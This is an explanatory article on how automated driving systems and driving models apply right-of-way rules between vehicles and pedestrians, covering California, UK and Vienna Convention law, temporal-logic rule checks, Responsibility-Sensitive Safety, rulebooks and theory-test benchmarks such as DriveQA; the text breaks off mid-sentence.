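# Right-of-way reasoning in autonomous vehicles: whether driving models can apply the rules of yielding among vehicles and pedestrians

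## Who must yield to whom, and what a driving model has to work out

Right of way, or priority, is the legal claim to go first where the paths of two road users cross. Every driver learns rules about it: who goes first at a junction without signs, when a turning car has to wait, what a driver owes a person on a crossing. An automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver, has to apply the same rules, and often several together. In a mixed interaction it must settle priority with at least one vehicle and one vulnerable road user at once. (A vulnerable road user is a person on the road without a vehicle body for protection, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a wheelchair user.)

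The rules vary somewhat from place to place, and three legal texts show the range. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), or Vienna Convention, is a treaty whose member states agree to keep their own traffic rules in line with it in substance. California's *Vehicle Code* is state law and applies on streets where robotaxis carry passengers. The UK Highway Code, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales, mixes law with advice. According to its *Introduction*, a driver who breaks a rule containing the word MUST commits an offence. Breaking a rule that uses "should" is not in itself an offence, but a court may use it as evidence of liability.

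### Priority as a duty to yield

Lawmakers usually define one road user's priority as another's duty to yield (in British usage, to give way). According to the opening of *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* in Britain's Highway Code, the rules "do not give you the right of way in any circumstance" and only advise drivers when to give way to others.

To yield is to slow, stop or wait so that the road user with priority need not change speed or direction. The legal definitions are a little looser. Under the *Convention on Road Traffic*, a driver who must give way may not move on if this might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. The driver can apparently pull out if an approaching car would only have to ease off slightly, but not if it would have to brake hard. California's test is whether the other vehicle is close enough to be a "hazard"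 or an "immediate hazard". Neither text gives a figure in metres or seconds. Human drivers judge the gap by eye, but researchers who turn the rules into logic for a computer have to pick a number.

Priority can also shift from one driver to another within a few seconds. In California, once a driver at an ordinary stop sign has yielded to the traffic that posed an immediate hazard, that driver may enter the intersection, and everyone else approaching must yield to them. The same applies to a driver who has waited, with the indicator on, to turn left. Who has priority therefore depends on what has happened so far, as well as on the junction and the cars present.

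### The main rules

*Signals and signs.* Under the *Convention on Road Traffic*, instructions from an official directing traffic override everything else. Traffic lights override priority signs, and lights, signs and markings all override general rules such as priority to the right.

Under the Convention, a driver with a green light must still stay out of the intersection if traffic is so dense that the car would probably get stuck and block cross traffic. The driver must also not obstruct pedestrians who have already stepped on to the crossing. According to the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, a red light stops oncoming cars when a driver turns on a green arrow, but a driver turning on a flashing yellow arrow must yield to them.

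When traffic lights fail, the right-of-way rules depend on the country. Drivers in California treat the junction as an all-way stop. Under The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, British drivers treat it as an unmarked junction and proceed with great care. Nobody has priority at an unmarked junction, according to another part of the Code.

In states that drive on the right, Article 18 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* requires a driver at an intersection to give way to vehicles coming from the right, a rule known as priority to the right. However, a driver coming out of a property or off a dirt track yields to vehicles on the road from either side, and all other vehicles yield to trams. States that drive on the left may set their own rules.

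Under California's *Vehicle Code section 21800*, a car already in the intersection has priority, and the car on the right goes first only if two cars enter at the same time from different roads. A car on the left that arrives two seconds before the other therefore goes first in California, but may well have to wait in a country that applies Article 18 as written. Where one road ends at the junction, a driver on it yields to traffic on the road that continues, whichever side that traffic comes from.

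*Order of arrival.* At an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, most North American drivers follow the rule of first come, first served, but some state statutes don't spell it out. Section 21800 of California's Vehicle Code covers only the duty to yield to a vehicle already in the intersection and the tie, in which the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. The first-come rule is in the state's driver handbook. The Kitsap Daily News, a local newspaper in Washington State, points out that "first to arrive" is an interpretation of that state's law, which only requires drivers to yield to vehicles in the intersection or dangerously close to it. Florida's statute does include the rule, and the driver of the first vehicle to stop is the first to proceed.

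The manuals leave gaps. When two cars face each other and arrive together, neither is on the other's right. Pennsylvania's *Online Driver's Manual* lets both go with caution, watching for turns. British Columbia's manual has the car turning left yield to the one going straight, but Castanet Kamloops' *Who goes first at a four-way stop?* notes that the manual omits other combinations, such as one car turning right and the other left into the same road. In that case, the right-turning car goes first under the general rule on left turns. The tie rule also fails to settle who goes first when four cars stop at the same moment, because each must yield to the car on its right. Drivers sort this out with a wave or a small movement forward.

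A driver who turns left in California yields to every oncoming vehicle close enough to be a hazard "at any time during the turning movement". The driver must therefore predict whether a car that is far away when the turn begins will arrive before the turn ends. In Britain, where the turn across oncoming traffic is to the right, the driver waits for a safe gap. Under Rule H3 of The Highway Code, a turning driver should also not cause cyclists going straight ahead to stop or swerve.

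California's Vehicle Code section 21950 requires drivers to yield to pedestrians crossing the road in a marked crosswalk or in an unmarked crosswalk at an intersection. An unmarked crosswalk is roughly the path the sidewalk would take if it continued across the road. It has no painted lines to detect, so a camera-based system has to infer it from the shape of the intersection.

The three texts differ on pedestrians waiting at the kerb. California's section protects a pedestrian "crossing the roadway", which on its plain wording leaves out someone waiting to cross. The *Convention on Road Traffic* goes further by requiring drivers near a crossing without signals not to endanger pedestrians "using, or about to use" it and to stop for them if necessary. Rule H2 of The Highway Code goes furthest. At a junction, even one with no marked crossing, a driver "should" give way to pedestrians "crossing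 or waiting to cross" the road the driver is turning into or out of. At a zebra crossing, the driver MUST give way to people already on it and should give way to people waiting.

The British wording dates from 29 January 2022, according to the official notice, *Changes to The Highway Code* (2022). In one of the first comments under the notice, a reader asked whether traffic leaving a fast roundabout now had to stop for someone waiting at the exit. The benchmark GeoDrive-Bench has since used differences of this kind to test models.

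Outside crosswalks, California's *Vehicle Code section 21954* requires pedestrians, rather than drivers, to yield when a vehicle is close enough to be an immediate hazard. This rule is hard to reconcile with the California DMV handbook's statement that "Pedestrians always have the right-of-way." The handbook's version is safer to drive by, but a model trained only on it would get some questions about the law wrong.

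Some rules suspend the usual order of right of way. When an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren and red light on, drivers in California must pull over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stay there until it has passed. Pedestrians must also leave the roadway. The Highway Code's *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)* gives British drivers more discretion. It advises them to consider the vehicle's route and take appropriate action to let it pass while still complying with all traffic signs, so crossing a red light to make room goes against the advice.

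California's Vehicle Code section 22454 requires drivers coming from either direction to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing, except on some divided and multi-lane roads. Drivers must wait until the lights stop flashing, however large the gap and whether or not a child is in sight. Waymo's robotaxis have broken this rule even though it is simple. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers are only expected to pass a stationary school bus carefully and slowly.

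### The duty of care

A driver with priority must still try to avoid hitting someone who has none. All three texts contain this duty of care in some form. California requires pedestrians to yield outside crosswalks, but under the same section drivers must still take due care for the safety of any pedestrian on the road. The California Supreme Court applied an earlier version of the section to a pedestrian who had broken a local ordinance by crossing where they did. The court held that this breach did not automatically make the pedestrian negligent, that the state code did not prohibit crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the driver still owed a duty of care.

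Those with the right of way also have duties. Pedestrians in California may not suddenly leave the kerb and walk or run into the path of a vehicle that is too close, and the driver of an emergency vehicle must drive with due regard for everyone's safety even with the siren on. In Britain, Rule H1 of The Highway Code places the greatest responsibility on the people in charge of the most dangerous vehicles, because of the physical harm those vehicles can do, though everyone has some responsibility. By the Code's figures, a car at 40 mph will probably kill a pedestrian it hits, while at 20 mph the chance of death is about 1 in 20.

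For a driving system, the duty is a check on the result of the priority rules. When those rules allow the car to go, the system must still predict whether anyone is about to break the rules in front of it, and give way if so. Much of this has to happen in advance. Under the *Convention on Road Traffic*, a driver must be able to stop within the distance they can see and short of any foreseeable obstruction, and must approach intersections slowly enough to let vehicles with priority pass. Deciding which obstructions are foreseeable takes judgement. The Highway Code gives the example of a child looking the other way, who may step into the road without seeing the car.

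The duty of care also makes bad driving harder to define. A car that brakes for every person near a kerb never violates a pedestrian's priority, but it holds up traffic and may get hit from behind. Article 17 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* forbids abrupt braking unless safety requires it. A fair test therefore has to include scenes where the car should go.

### A worked example: the all-way stop

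For example, two cars might reach an all-way stop in California, where traffic keeps to the right, at the same time. Car A comes from the south and will turn left onto the western road. Car B comes from the north and will go straight. A pedestrian is walking across the western road, in the crosswalk that A will have to drive over. Car A is the ego vehicle, the one whose decision is being tested.

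Car A is turning left, so it must yield to car B under the rule on left turns. The tie rule for all-way stops does not apply because it covers vehicles from different roads, and A and B are facing each other on the same road. Subdivision (e)(3) of California's section 21800 also excludes cases in which vehicles approach from opposite directions and one is turning left.

A must also yield to the pedestrian, under section 21950, because their paths cross in the crosswalk and the pedestrian is already in it. B and the pedestrian do not conflict, because B leaves by the southern road and does not cross the western crosswalk. B and the pedestrian can therefore move at the same time, and A goes last. Even after B has cleared the intersection, A must wait if the pedestrian is still in its path.

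Now suppose A has clearly stopped before B reaches its line. By the handbook's rule, A goes before B. DriveSmartBC's *Who Goes First at a 4-Way Stop in BC?* gives the same order for British Columbia, regardless of which direction each car intends to travel. With the pedestrian included, the order is pedestrian, then A, then B, because the cars' order of arrival doesn't affect their duty to someone in the crosswalk.

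While A waits for the pedestrian, B has stopped and has a clear path. By the time the crosswalk is clear, B may well count as an oncoming vehicle close enough to be a hazard, and California's section on left turns contains no exception for the car that arrived first. If B starts to move, the driver of A should let it go, regardless of the handbook's order. A's claim would be stronger in Florida, where the order of stopping is in the statute.

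If the pedestrian is instead on the kerb when the two cars arrive together, B still goes ahead of A, but the pedestrian's place in the order depends on which text the driver follows. Under the wording of section 21950, the pedestrian is not yet crossing, so A may turn once B has passed, and the order is B, A, pedestrian. Under the California DMV handbook, a pedestrian who makes eye contact with the driver counts as ready to cross and the driver should yield, so the order becomes B, pedestrian, A. A British driver making the mirror-image turn should also wait under Rule H2, whether or not the pedestrian makes eye contact.

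### Four things a model has to do

Whoever or whatever drives car A has to get through four steps.

1. It has to see the relevant facts. These include the stop signs on the other approaches (if B has none, different rules apply), which car stopped first, whether B is signalling a turn, and whether the pedestrian is on the road or on the kerb. Some of them, such as the order of arrival, are missing from any single image.
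2. It has to select the rules that those facts bring into play, for the right country or state. In the example this means the rule on left turns and the rule on crosswalks, and leaving aside the tie rule that seems to fit.
3. It has to rank the rules when they point in different directions. If A arrived first, order of arrival favours going and the crosswalk rule requires waiting. The crosswalk rule prevails.
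4. It has to act in time. A must hold still while the duty lasts, keep watching in case something changes, and then actually go when its turn comes. For a car that is already moving the margin is small: at 20 mph it covers about nine metres every second, so a correct decision that comes a second late may be worthless.

Failures at any of these steps can look the same to a bystander, but each needs a different fix. If A drives at the pedestrian, it may have failed to detect them, applied only the first-come, first-served rule, or determined that it should stop but braked too late.

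Correct behaviour can also be misleading. In the original version of the example, a model that has overlooked the pedestrian still waits at the line because of B. Its mistake shows only after B has gone, so a test that ends before then will record a pass. A model that always waits, regardless of who has right of way, would also do well on that version. Changing one fact at a time can catch both failures. With B removed, the model that overlooked the pedestrian drives off. If the pedestrian is then removed too, the model that always waits stays at the line even though it has no one to yield to.

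### The systems and how researchers test them

Driving systems differ in where these steps take place. In modular software, one program detects and tracks the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, and a planner chooses what the car does. Engineers can write a right-of-way rule into the planner. If the car fails to yield to a pedestrian, they can check whether the pedestrian ever appeared in the list of detected objects.

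An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data directly into a planned path or controls. It learns something like the rule in section 21801 from examples of driving, without anyone needing to write the rule into it, and may also pick up the habits of drivers who roll through stop signs. It is difficult to find out which rule the model has learned because it may not store rules in a separate place, so testers mostly have to infer the rule from what the car does.

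A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Testers can show it the all-way stop and ask who goes first and why, which makes its knowledge of the rules much easier to examine. A good answer is weaker evidence of how the model would drive, because answering doesn't require it to control a vehicle. The categories overlap, since some developers build language models into systems that plan a path.

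The tests come in two forms. An open-loop test uses recorded or fixed scenes, and the model's answer does not change what happens next. Examples include a photograph of the all-way stop with four possible answers, and a recorded drive in which researchers compare the model's planned path with the human driver's. Such tests are easy to run in large numbers, and a tester can aim each question at one of the four steps, for example by stating all the facts in words so that the model doesn't have to interpret an image. But they show little about timing, because a model that would have crept over the line gets the next recorded frame as if it had stayed still.

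In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the model drives and the scene responds to what it does. If A creeps forward, B may brake and the pedestrian may step back, and the model has to handle the situation it has created. Of the two kinds of test, this one is much closer to the real task and is the only one that fully tests the fourth step. But the result depends on how the simulated people behave. A pedestrian programmed to keep walking regardless will expose late braking that would go unnoticed with a more cautious one. Testers also can't tell from a simulated collision which of the earlier steps went wrong unless they can look inside the system or rerun the scene with one fact changed.

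## Writing priority rules as logic that a computer can check

Engineers can check whether a car yielded correctly by having a person watch the drive, or by writing the rule as a formula that a program can check. The program takes a record of the position and speed of each road user at each moment of the drive, and returns whether the car followed the rule.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) divides the work of writing such a formula into codification and concretisation. Codification puts the legal sentence into logical form, with any exceptions included in the rule's conditions. Concretisation defines the sentence's terms in metres and seconds, and most of the arguments are about these definitions.

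### From the German traffic code to a formula

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did both for German intersections. They started from the national traffic regulations and used court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers to fill in what the regulations leave open. Their formulas are in metric temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then":

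- G p: p holds at every moment from now on.
- F p: p holds at some moment in the future.
- X p: p holds at the next time step.
- O p: p held at least once in the past.
- p S q: p has held ever since q did.

An interval limits how far an operator reaches, so F[0,1] p means that p will hold at some point within the next second.

The letters p and q stand for predicates, statements about the traffic that are true or false at any moment. Some need only a simple measurement, such as "is at a standstill", which is true if the car's speed is within 0.1 m/s of zero. "Has priority over" needs a lookup table that gives each sign a number: 1 for a stop sign, 2 for a yield sign, 3 for no sign, and 4 or 5 on a priority road, depending on which way the car is going. The car with the higher number has priority. If the numbers are equal and there are no working traffic lights, the car coming from the right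 has priority.

A car is "in the conflict area" of another if it is inside the junction, on a stretch of road that the other car's path also covers, and the two came in from different approaches. The researchers use this definition to build a predicate for not endangering another car. While the ego vehicle is in the other car's path, the other car must be more than a second away from the conflict area, and the ego vehicle must not be making it brake. The ego vehicle counts as making the other car brake if that car is within 15 m behind it and slowing by at least 1 m/s². If the other car is in the conflict area first, the ego vehicle must stay out until half a second after the other car has left.

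Slightly simplified, the rule on left turns then looks like this:

G( turnsLeft(ego) and oncoming(other, ego) and not hasPriority(ego, other) → outsideJunction(ego) or G notEndanger(ego, other) )

Whenever the ego vehicle is turning left across the path of an oncoming car and no sign gives it priority over that car, it must either be outside the junction or not endanger the other car from that moment on.

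A monitoring program goes through the record of a drive step by step, computes the predicates and reports whether the formula held for each other car. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users against their rules. At two real German intersections with priority signs, filmed by drone, almost all drivers obeyed the rules on priority and left turns. About 90% obeyed the stop-sign rule, which required them to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line. Many of the others rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just past it. In simulated traffic with lights, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

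The 90% pass rate makes the drivers' compliance look better than it was, because a formula of the form "if p, then q" counts as true whenever p is false. A driver who never meets a stop sign passes automatically, and most of the recorded drivers never met one. If one driver in five had met one, a 10% failure rate overall would mean that half of those drivers failed. However, the researchers chose the three-second requirement themselves, and a driver who stopped completely for two seconds would also fail.

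### The all-way stop as a set of formulas

These German rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists and crossings, and none of them deals with order of arrival. The Californian all-way stop from the previous section therefore needs some new parts. Four formulas cover the duties of car A, which is turning left, towards the oncoming car B and the pedestrian P on the crosswalk:

| Duty | Formula | In words |
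|---|---|---|
| Stopping | G( crossesLine(A) → O stoppedAtLine(A) ) | When A crosses its stop line, it must already have stopped there. |
| Order of arrival | G( crossesLine(A) and atLine(B) → first(A, B) ) | A may set off while B is still waiting only if A stopped first. |
| Left turn | G( inJunction(A) → notEndanger(A, B) ) | While A is in the junction, it must not endanger B. |
| Crosswalk | G( onCrosswalk(P) → not entersCrosswalk(A) ) | A may not drive on to the crosswalk while P is on it. |

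The predicate atLine(A) is true from the moment A stops at its line until it crosses it. A crosses the line when the line is in front of it now and no longer in front of it at the next time step, and entersCrosswalk works the same way. Order of arrival needs the "since" operator:

first(A, B) = atLine(A) S ( atLine(A) and not atLine(B) )

That is, A has been at its line ever since some moment when A was there and B was not.

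If both cars stop at the same time step, first(A, B) is false and A must wait until B has set off. The left-turn and crosswalk formulas then require A to stay clear of B and the pedestrian, which gives the order found earlier. If A stopped clearly earlier, it may set off first, but the left-turn formula still applies if B starts to move.

Writing the rules as formulas means settling details that a driver's handbook can leave open. In data with ten frames a second, A counts as first if it stops a tenth of a second before B, a difference neither driver would notice. The formula therefore needs a tolerance, which somebody has to choose. The crosswalk formula requires A to stop even when P has nearly reached the far kerb and is well clear of A's lane. It also doesn't cover a pedestrian who is still waiting, so a British version would need another predicate for "waiting to cross".

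A car that never moves satisfies all four formulas. To rule that out, the programmer can add F leavesJunction(A), which requires the car to leave the junction eventually. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) likewise requires that a car never be on a crosswalk while a pedestrian is, and that it eventually reach its target. But "eventually" has no deadline, so a car that blocks the junction for ten minutes before leaving would still satisfy the formula. A 30-second limit, written F[0,30], would reject that car, but it would also reject one that rightly waits 40 seconds for a school class to cross.

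### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A planner can use such formulas to choose a path, but they don't specify how much a car may assume about other road users. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) addresses this with a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The three worked at Mobileye, which develops driving systems.

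No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead defines how careful a car has to be never to cause one. It is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, based on five common-sense rules. The rule on priority is "Right-of-way is given, not taken." Under the other four, a car should not hit another from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should take care where visibility is limited, and should avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

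Each rule defines a safe distance and how a car must react when the distance is no longer safe. Where two routes cross and one has priority, the car on the other route is at a safe distance if it could still stop before the crossing point, even after accelerating as hard as the model allows during its response time. If it gets any closer, it has to brake, and the car with priority can drive on normally.

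Suppose B has priority and A fails to yield. If A is already in the junction and B has room to stop, B must brake. The paper's example is a car stuck in an intersection on a red light while another approaches on green. The green light gives the second car's route priority, but its driver still has to stop for the obstruction. If A is still moving and should have braked, B must take evasive action, provided that some manoeuvre would avoid the collision if A continued unchanged. The manoeuvre must also be compatible with B's duties to everyone else, so B doesn't have to swerve into a cyclist's path to avoid hitting A.

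Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if all road users kept to these rules and to the model's limits on braking and acceleration. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) backs up the longitudinal part of this, which concerns distances along the road, with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. The proofs depend on the limits. If a car in front brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the car behind may hit it even while following the rules.

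Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis because it was not derived from any national law. Its developers would presumably answer that they derived it from the duty of care, which courts apply, and they also want regulators to set its numerical values. But a car could satisfy RSS and still break a country's specific rules, such as one on stopping for a school bus.

### A pedestrian who steps out

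A car travels some distance before its brakes come on and some more while it slows down. At speed v, with response time t and braking b, the total is v × t + v² / (2 × b). For a car doing 13 m/s (29 mph), with a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s²:

13 × 0.5 + 13² / (2 × 6) = 6.5 + 14.1 = 20.6 m

This assumes a constant speed during the response time. The RSS formula allows for acceleration during that time, which at 2 m/s² would raise the distance to about 23.1 m.

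If a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, the car can't stop in time. It travels 6.5 m before braking, then brakes over the remaining 8.5 m and hits the pedestrian at about 8 m/s (18 mph). If the pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, the car hits them at about 11 m/s (25 mph). Braking reduces the impact speed in both cases, but the car could have avoided the collision only by swerving or by driving slower to begin with.

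Under RSS, whether the car was at fault depends on who had priority. In one example from the paper, a pedestrian stands at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume the pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk, and it can drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is farther away than its safe distance, the car must brake and let them cross. If they step out when the car is closer than that and it hits them, the car is not responsible.

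On a typical residential street, RSS gives pedestrians priority, and the car has to be able to stop short of anywhere they could get to. For someone standing still, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that this area has a radius of half a metre, assuming a reaction time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². The car therefore has to slow down before anyone moves. To stop within 10 m, with the same response time and brakes as above, it can travel at no more than about 8.4 m/s (19 mph).

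The weak point is the assumption that people without priority will stay where they are. It would cover the child in the Highway Code's example, who is "on the sidewalk" but looking the other way. The authors argue that driving would be impossible if drivers had to assume the worst of everyone, so a usable rule has to state which assumptions are reasonable. A regulator who wanted cars to slow down near schools could give pedestrians priority there, but the car can follow such a rule only if someone has anticipated the situation.

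### Rulebooks: which rule to break

When every option breaks a rule, a yes-or-no check rejects them all. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method for such cases that they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook gives a compliant outcome a score of zero and worse violations higher scores. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

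The rules also have a ranking, which can leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule.

For example, a car comes upon an obstacle too late to stop. It can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or cross a double solid line into an empty lane. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line. Crossing does worse on the line rule but better on the higher-ranked collision rule, so it is at least as good as staying. The reverse is not true, because staying does no better on any rule ranked above the collision rule, so the car crosses the line.

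The ranking matters more when there is an oncoming vehicle in the other lane. Censi and colleagues simulated a car doing 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 m away, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car could not avoid a collision. When its only rule was to minimise impact speed, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When the researchers ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed.

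For this reason, the authors think engineers shouldn't choose the rankings that affect safety and liability. They want national or global regulations to set those rankings after a public debate, and manufacturers to choose the rest. A shared rulebook could then have local additions. A British version would rank stopping at a red light above making room for an ambulance, as the Highway Code does, and another country could reverse the two.

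The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. The authors estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. Under a strict ranking, a tiny improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. To avoid this problem, the authors allow rules of equal rank to be combined in a weighted sum, but engineers must then choose the weights.

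### Rule checks as input and as reward

Two works from late 2026 connect this kind of logic to learned models. Chouai, Okumus and Kugele (2026), in *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics*, compute 83 predicates from recorded drives and give them to a vision-language model as text. One of them is yieldsTo. A car yields to another road user if all of these hold:

- The other road user crosses in front of the car.
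- Both are moving towards the crossing point and would reach it within 2.5 seconds of each other.
- The car slows by at least 0.75 m/s or 15% of its earlier speed, whichever is more. For a car doing 13 m/s, that is about 2 m/s.
- The car keeps out of the crossing point until the other has cleared it, and then drives on.
- The car does not have a red light.

This definition describes behaviour and leaves out who had the legal duty to yield. If B has priority and slows down because A has wrongly pulled out, B can count as yielding to A. A car that has been standing at a stop line for a while doesn't count as yielding, because it has no speed to lose. To find out whether a car yielded when it should have, a checker would also need a priority predicate.

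The researchers compared the predicate with human labels for 115 candidate cases from the nuPlan dataset and 100 from nuScenes. The F1 scores were 0.88 on nuPlan and 0.90 on nuScenes. (F1 combines the share of reported cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the predicate finds, and 1 is perfect.) They excluded cases that the labellers found ambiguous, which made up between 2% and 3% of the total across all predicates but may be the cases that matter most for right of way.

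They then tested the model LLaVA-OneVision-7B on 1,801 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes, where chance level is 25%. Adding the predicates to the images raised its accuracy from 53.2% to 71.5% on traffic lights and from 82.9% to 89.0% on recommending an action. Raw measurements helped less, and on questions about the ego vehicle's manoeuvre they lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 63.4%, while predicates raised it to 83.9%. So the model seems to benefit from being given the relations between road users instead of having to work them out. However, the predicates came from the datasets' annotations, and a real car would have to compute them from its own sensors.

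In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) used rule checks to train a driving model. The model is Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, with an added output for throttle and steering. They first fine-tuned it to imitate a rule-based driving program, using about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator.

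In a second stage, the model proposed four actions for each scene. A checker projected each action a short way into the future and tested it against three parts of the Highway Code: safe speed, following distance and the priority of vulnerable road users. Actions earned a higher reward if they followed the rules and stayed close to what the driving program had done. For instance, when someone is crossing or waiting to cross a road that the car is turning into, the car passes the priority check if it starts to slow down as required.

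The researchers tested the result on about 3,600 new images. Each rule is scored from −1 (always broken when it applied) to +1 (always kept). The last column is for the best of three training methods.

| Measure | After imitation only | After training with rule checks |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Priority of vulnerable road users | −1.00 | 1.00 |

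After training by imitation alone, the model had an overall pass rate of 92.9% but never slowed down in the scenes where it had to yield. The driving program it copied reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead, and may never have given it an example of slowing down for someone waiting at the kerb.

The improvement in yielding is large, but the best version also braked more on straight stretches. It chose to brake there 38.7% of the time, against about 30% for the other two methods, and accelerated 4% of the time instead of about 10%. The reward included nothing for reaching a destination. The model's throttle moved closer to the driving program's, which suggests that it wasn't just braking everywhere, but the test doesn't directly measure needless stops.

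It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the priority rule. When Dagda and colleagues left that rule out of the reward, priority violations rose from 0% to 6.1%, but they also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and to 4.4% without the distance rule. And because the test was open-loop, it doesn't show whether a car that started to brake for a pedestrian would have stopped in time.

### Vague words, intentions and faulty perception

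The first objection to this approach is that laws are vague on purpose. The Vienna Convention prohibits forcing other drivers to change speed "abruptly". The German checker reports a violation when the other car brakes at 1 m/s², a rate at which a car travelling at 13 m/s would take 13 seconds to stop. It can therefore fail a driver who complied with the Convention's wording. It also can't determine why the other car braked, so it may report a failure to yield when that car's driver slowed down to read a street sign.

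Defenders can reply that every driving system has some such threshold, including a learned model in which nobody can find it, and that a written number can at least be corrected. Court decisions can help in choosing the threshold. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) used them, along with the German regulations and the Vienna Convention, to make the rules for interstates precise. Formalizing rules this way is slow, though. Manas (2023) points out that it takes expertise in both the subject and logic, and that somebody then has to connect the formal rules to sensor data.

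Intentions are harder to formalise because no sensor measures them. German law requires drivers to let people cross if they recognisably want to use a pedestrian crossing. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) uses position to infer this intention, assuming that a pedestrian close to the crossing intends to cross. A car following such a rule would stop for someone chatting beside the crossing, and might not slow down for someone running towards the crossing from farther away. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (2022) makes the same assumption but concedes that court rulings could refine or even refute it. Because the assumption is written down, an engineer can find and replace it if that happens.

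Another option is to treat the pedestrian's behaviour as uncertain and limit the risk. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* does this in simulation, with a penalty of 8 for hitting the pedestrian and an adjustable risk threshold. At thresholds of 0.1, 1 and 5, the car stopped before the crosswalk, slightly closer to it as the threshold rose. At 10, the risk no longer affected the car's driving, and it hit the pedestrian. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the paper reports that no setting gave reasonable behaviour in harder cases such as unprotected turns, where a car turns across oncoming traffic without a signal of its own.

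Errors in perception affect all of these methods. If the car doesn't detect a pedestrian, onCrosswalk(P) is false and the crosswalk formula is satisfied even if the car drives at them. Scoring can fail in the same way. In the tests by Dagda and colleagues, a second vision-language model supplied the facts about each scene. If it overlooked a pedestrian, the priority rule would not have applied and the driving model could not have failed it.

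Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object, and testing each system separately on recorded data. If each system misses something dangerous about once in 30,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. That would meet their target of one fatality per billion hours of driving. They estimate that confirming this rate would otherwise take about 30 billion miles of test driving. However, the failures are not always independent, because heavy rain or a parked van can make a camera and a laser scanner fail at the same time.

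## DriveQA: a driving theory test for language models

Learner drivers usually have to pass a written test on the rules of the road before they get a licence. Researchers have given language models similar tests to find out whether they know the rules and can apply them to a scene, without requiring the models to drive. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) introduced DriveQA, a benchmark of about 474,000 multiple-choice questions. Around 400,000 of them ask who goes first at an intersection.

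An earlier benchmark, IDKB (Intelligent Driving Knowledge Base), covers more countries. In *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected driving handbooks and theory tests from 15 countries and added simulated pictures of traffic signs, for a total of about a million items. Of the 15 vision-language models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, scoring 0.64 out of 1 overall, while most of the freely downloadable models scored between 0.35 and 0.40. GPT-4o correctly answered 87% of the multiple-choice questions on simulated signs, but only 53% of those from theory tests. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) doubled the theory score of one small model, MiniCPM-V2.5, from 0.23 to 0.46. IDKB simulates only signs, while DriveQA also simulates intersections.

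### Building the questions

For the text part of DriveQA, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions by hand. They gave these to GPT-4o as examples and had it generate many more from the official driver's handbooks of the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. People then checked the questions against the handbooks and threw out ambiguous or inconsistent ones, which left 26,143. One is about what is true of a left turn on a green arrow.

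This method may favour GPT-4o, which was later tested on questions it had largely written. Discarding ambiguous questions also probably removed some cases that handbooks leave open, such as two cars facing each other at an all-way stop.

The other 448,000 questions come with pictures. About 48,000 pictures show traffic signs in the CARLA simulator, to which the researchers added 220 US sign designs, and another 1,303 are real photographs of signs. The right-of-way questions use about 20,000 simulated pictures of T-junctions and crossroads. Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, in *Supplementary Material for Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, describe how a script makes them:

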